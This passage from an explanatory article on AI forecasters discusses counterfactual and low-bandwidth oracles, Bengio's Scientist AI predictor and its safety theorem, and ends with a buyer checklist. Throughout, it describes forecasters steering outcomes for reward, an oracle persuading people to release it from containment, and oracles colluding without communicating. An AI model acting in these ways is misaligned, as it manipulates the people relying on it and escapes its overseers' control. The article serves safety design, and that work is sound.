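
This is the best evidence so far for the generalisation route, because it shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes will be rewarded. A forecaster with that disposition would have a motive to steer outcomes once it believed its forecasts affected the ones it was scored on. However, Højmark and colleagues confine their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and on some of those tasks the models often failed to recall the beliefs they had been given. The o3 versions were also not the ones OpenAI released.

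The tasks also differed from forecasting. When a grader scores computer programs, a model can raise its score just by writing a different program. To raise its score by steering, a forecaster would have to account for people reading the forecast, predict how they would respond to each possible number, and accept a less accurate number in exchange for a more predictable event. Højmark and colleagues didn't ask any model to make a forecast that could affect its own outcome.

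## Designing AI predictors with no stake in the outcome

Even if developers can't tell from a model's track record whether it has learned to steer outcomes, they can try to ensure that steering never improves its score. One way is to score only the forecasts that nobody reads. Another is to train the model only on a fixed dataset and never add data from after deployment.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

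Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the first method and called it a counterfactual oracle. For each question, a random draw decides whether to hide the oracle's answer. If it does, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. Otherwise the oracle gets zero reward and users then read the answer. In symbols,

reward = I × S(F, o),

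where o is the answer, F is the outcome, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle can earn a reward only when the answer has no readers, so its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it.

Suppose someone asks for a forecast of a company's share price three months from now. If nobody reads the forecast, the price will average $100, with a standard deviation of $20. A published forecast of zero would scare off investors and customers and bankrupt the company. A published forecast of $100 would attract buyers and raise the average price to $110.

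| Forecast | Average price if hidden | Expected squared error if hidden | Average price if read | Expected squared error if read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | 10,400 | $0 | 0 |
| $100 | $100 | 400 | $110 | 500 |

An oracle scored on the forecasts that people read would score best with a forecast that bankrupts the company. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on the answers that the system hides, so it scores best by answering $100, even if the system hides only one answer in a hundred.

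Training on past questions can't show whether a model has learned to report what is likely or whatever will score best. Random hiding also helps with this problem, because the oracle can't know in advance which answers people will read. If it picks a forecast of zero for its effect on readers, it will sometimes be scored when nobody has read the forecast, and it will then be wrong by about $100. A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, drawing on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, adds that the scored questions are a random sample of the live ones, so they stay up to date as the world changes.

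A system scored only on the answers it hides accumulates training data slowly. If it hides 1% of answers, it takes 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored ones, and 1,000 users get no answer. A developer could train on past questions first and use the hidden answers to keep the model current. The questions must also have outcomes that a machine can check. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

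### A forecast for a world without readers

In the example, the honest answer of $100 is $10 too low once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden. But for a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The only forecast that would be right after publication is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

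A counterfactual oracle suits a client who keeps the forecast private and is too small to move the outcome. It also suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-negating. An engineer who asks where the next accident will happen, for example, wants to know what would happen without a warning, and hopes the warning will make the forecast wrong. The paper also proposes hiding answers only inside the system's planning model, so that every real user still gets one. The answers then depend on how accurately the system models a world in which nobody reads them.

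### Short answers and multiple oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke also worried that a very capable oracle could write an answer that persuaded people to release it from containment. Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. For instance, it might pick which of 32 companies' shares will do best next week and receive a reward based on the rank of the company it picked.

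Making an oracle choose from a list of answers limits what it can say but leaves its incentive to steer the outcome, because users read the answer before the system scores it. For example, naming a company may push up its share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after it is published. An oracle limited to a list can also give advice. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong suggests asking which research team to fund. Users would fund that team and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle if its choice did better.

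Both designs can fail when there is more than one oracle. Suppose two counterfactual oracles forecast the company that would make a profit of 6, and people react to one published forecast as strongly as to two. When the system hides the first oracle's forecast, people still read the second's. If the second forecasts 6, the first learns to forecast 7.8. The second then learns to forecast 8.88, and both forecasts eventually rise to 10.5. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the same process with two AI companies whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices. In this case the result is an accurate public forecast. But if the response function has several fixed points, as in the bank example, the oracles could settle on a harmful one.

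One oracle can cause the same problem if its users ask again. A user whose answer was hidden will be tempted to rephrase the question or try another oracle. If the user reads the new answer, the outcome used to score the hidden answer will reflect the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after the system hides an answer.

The designs also assume that the oracle's choices depend only on its reward for the current question. An oracle whose choices also depended on the rewards of later copies of itself could use its current answer to increase those rewards. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* warns that two oracles might even cooperate without communicating, each writing an answer that benefits the other. Rubi and Johannes think ordinary training may well produce a system whose choices depend only on the current question's reward,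 but they know of no way to make this more likely.

### The Scientist AI predictor

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst about the oracle's goals and tried to make them harmless. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead try to train a predictor that is very unlikely to develop goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to work on this design, which he calls Scientist AI.

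The predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and gives the probability that it is true. Training moves its answers towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and a fixed dataset.

A language model trained on ordinary text learns to imitate people, and Bengio and colleagues think it may also pick up people's goals. Most of Scientist AI's dataset instead consists of records of who said what. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company says that its product is safe. The dataset records only that the company said so on a certain date, and the predictor estimates the probability that the product is safe. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the dataset as facts.

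The central rule is that training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that the loss, the updates and the choice of which version to keep can't depend on the actual or expected effects of releasing the predictor's answers. A lender follows this rule when it fits a model to stored records, but breaks it if it tries forecasts of 8% and 12% on new borrowers and keeps the one with the lower loss.

Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike whenever the relabelling of future events preserves their starting probabilities. In one of their examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the forecast chance if the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could drive the number towards 5 by forecasting a 75% chance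 of moving up when the number is below 5 and a 25% chance when it is above 5. Its mirror image, with up and down swapped, would drive the number towards −5. Training that favoured the first predictor over the second would break the rule.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry doesn't exclude a predictor that drives the number towards zero, because that predictor is its own mirror image. It also wouldn't stop training from favouring a constant forecast of either 75% or 25% over one of 50%, since both make the steps easier to predict and cut the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.1875. The simpler requirement to keep live results out of training does prevent this.

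### Choosing which forecast comes true

The predictor may still have to forecast events that its answers affect. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an intervention, an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. A newspaper could ask for the chance of a bank run if it publishes a forecast of 10%, then 11%, and so on. Together, the answers give the response function. Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, then selects what to publish.

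In the bank example from the section on scoring, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The scaffold selects one of them using explicit criteria that people have audited, such as the lowest predicted harm, and publishes 10%. A forecaster seeking the best quadratic score would have published 100%.

The scaffold can also publish nothing. Before releasing an answer, it queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is published and if it isn't. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

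This moves the value judgement into code that people can inspect, but somebody still has to make that judgement. Most people would agree that a bank run is bad, but an election might have two self-fulfilling forecasts, one for each candidate. Both would be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, and a rule to minimise harm would require someone to say which candidate's victory is more harmful. Publishing nothing avoids the choice only if the scaffold's operators accept whatever happens without a forecast.

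If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the forecast closest to the result it would produce. For the bridge with the traffic officers, that forecast is 50%. Publishing it brings out the officers, who prevent most jams, but the scaffold would have picked it even if the officers had made traffic worse in some way the forecast didn't measure.

The method also requires the predictor to know how people will react. The two lenders in the first section have identical records, so a predictor trained on them couldn't tell which lender's forecasts affected defaults. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of an earlier version of the proposal, argues that nobody can learn causes from data without taking actions or making causal assumptions. A reply suggests useful assumptions, such as that causes usually come before their effects. This is true but doesn't help with the lenders,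 since the forecast comes before the default in both cases. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the dataset small experiments in which forecasts affect outcomes. These could teach the predictor that such effects exist, but not how strong they are at a particular lender.

### What the safety theorem proves

Even if training never rewards steering, it could produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of this. Designers first specify a harmful event. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, after the scaffold's safety check, raises the risk of that event by more than a chosen amount compared with releasing nothing. The theorem is

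probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Before training, when the network's parameters are random, some share of the predictors at each level of loss is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share at any level. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. If C is a million, the bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

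The proof uses the fact that, at each level of loss, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C × R, so the average share across all levels is also at most C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and the paper argues for this but doesn't prove it. Neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

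The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to miss the danger in 100 replies to each of them. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a neural network uses the same parameters to check every reply. If one predictor in 10,000 had a flaw that made it miss all these dangers, R could be as high as one in 10,000.

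The argument for C is that training does not directly reward dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something it does reward. This is plausible, but no one has measured how strong such correlations are.

The argument from coordinated errors also does little to rule out some of the simplest cases of steering. A single published forecast can start a bank run, so one bad answer from a predictor would be enough. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by isolated honest mistakes.

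The paper proves that the exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. For a real predictor, it assumes that training gets close enough to the posterior, that the predictor understands statements as people intend them, and that answers that are safe individually are also safe together. It gives requirements for converting text into records of who said what, but no finished algorithm, and it doesn't report a trained Scientist AI predictor. LawZero says that the case rests on assumptions and that the team has proposed experiments to test them.

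### Feedback from outside the training run

Bengio and colleagues allow a later training run's dataset to include outcomes observed after deployment. Each run follows the rule, but a series of runs can amount to the repeated retraining described earlier. For the fundraising project in the first section, the first model's forecast would still determine whether the project succeeds, although nothing in this process selects for a low loss.

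People can also bring back the incentive to steer outcomes when they choose between predictors. A buyer who compares live results is using deployment outcomes to select future predictors, which the paper's definition excludes, and runs the risk that Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed. The buyer could avoid this by comparing predictors only on hidden forecasts, the kind that a counterfactual oracle is scored on.

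The predictor might also develop a goal that its training never rewarded. Scientist AI can state the reasons for a forecast in ordinary language for auditors to check, but Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may hold beliefs it can't express this way. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the earlier proposal, doubts that a powerful predictor would be unaware of its own situation, and suggests that errors in its model of the world could act like persistent goals.

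Finally, a developer can build an agent around the predictor. The agent proposes actions, and the predictor estimates their risks. An agent that proposes many actions may find the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that proposes 5,000 harmful actions will get about five approved. This can happen even if the predictor has no goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives a simpler example: someone asks how to cure cancer, and the answer includes building an agent to do it.

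The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio discussed newer research that he believes can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to the podcast's summary, critics doubt the guarantees would hold in practice and expect the design to arrive too late to matter.

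### A checklist for buyers

A buyer can ask a vendor who claims that a predictor has no stake in its forecasts for the following evidence.

1. **Training outcomes.** Ask when each outcome was settled and whether anyone had acted on a forecast of it. Outcomes from before the first forecast, or from hidden forecasts, are the safest.
2. **Version history.** Ask for the results used to choose this version, including those of rejected versions. If live accuracy decided the choice, the process may have selected for steering.
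3. **Hidden forecasts.** Check that nobody asked another system the same question and that the predictor couldn't affect the record used for scoring.
4. **A publication test.** Ask for the chance of an event if no forecast is published. Tell the predictor in some trials that people will read its answer and in others that nobody will. The answer should stay the same.
5. **Response to forecasts.** Ask what would happen after each forecast that could be published, and what experiment or natural variation supports the estimates.
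6. **Choice of fixed point.** If several forecasts would come true, ask for the written rule that chooses between them and the name of the person who approved it.
7. **Later training.** Check that the vendor saves published forecasts with their outcomes and can show how the next version will use them.
8. **Connected agents.** Ask which systems act on the forecasts, and how many proposals they submit for each one the predictor approves.
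9. **Safety claims.** Ask which assumptions the vendor has tested on this predictor. A theorem about C × R is useful only with evidence that both numbers are small.
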